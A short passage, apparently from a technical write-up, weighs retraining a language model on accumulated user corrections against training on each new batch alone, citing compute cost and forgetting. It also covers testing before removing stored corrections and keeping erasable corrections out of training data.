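Regular training also takes more and more compute. If ten equal batches of corrections arrive over time and each run trains on all the material so far, the runs process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches in total. Training on each new batch alone would process only ten, but the model might then lose some of what it had learned earlier. This loss can be large, as it was in MeMo's merged model.

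After each round of training, the developer would have to test the new model on the old questions before deleting any corrections from the store. Deleting them too soon could bring back the mistakes, but keeping them all would add unnecessary text to the prompt and could cause the model to over-apply what it had already learned. A correction that a user might later ask to erase should never enter the training data, because deleting it from the store would no longer remove its effect.
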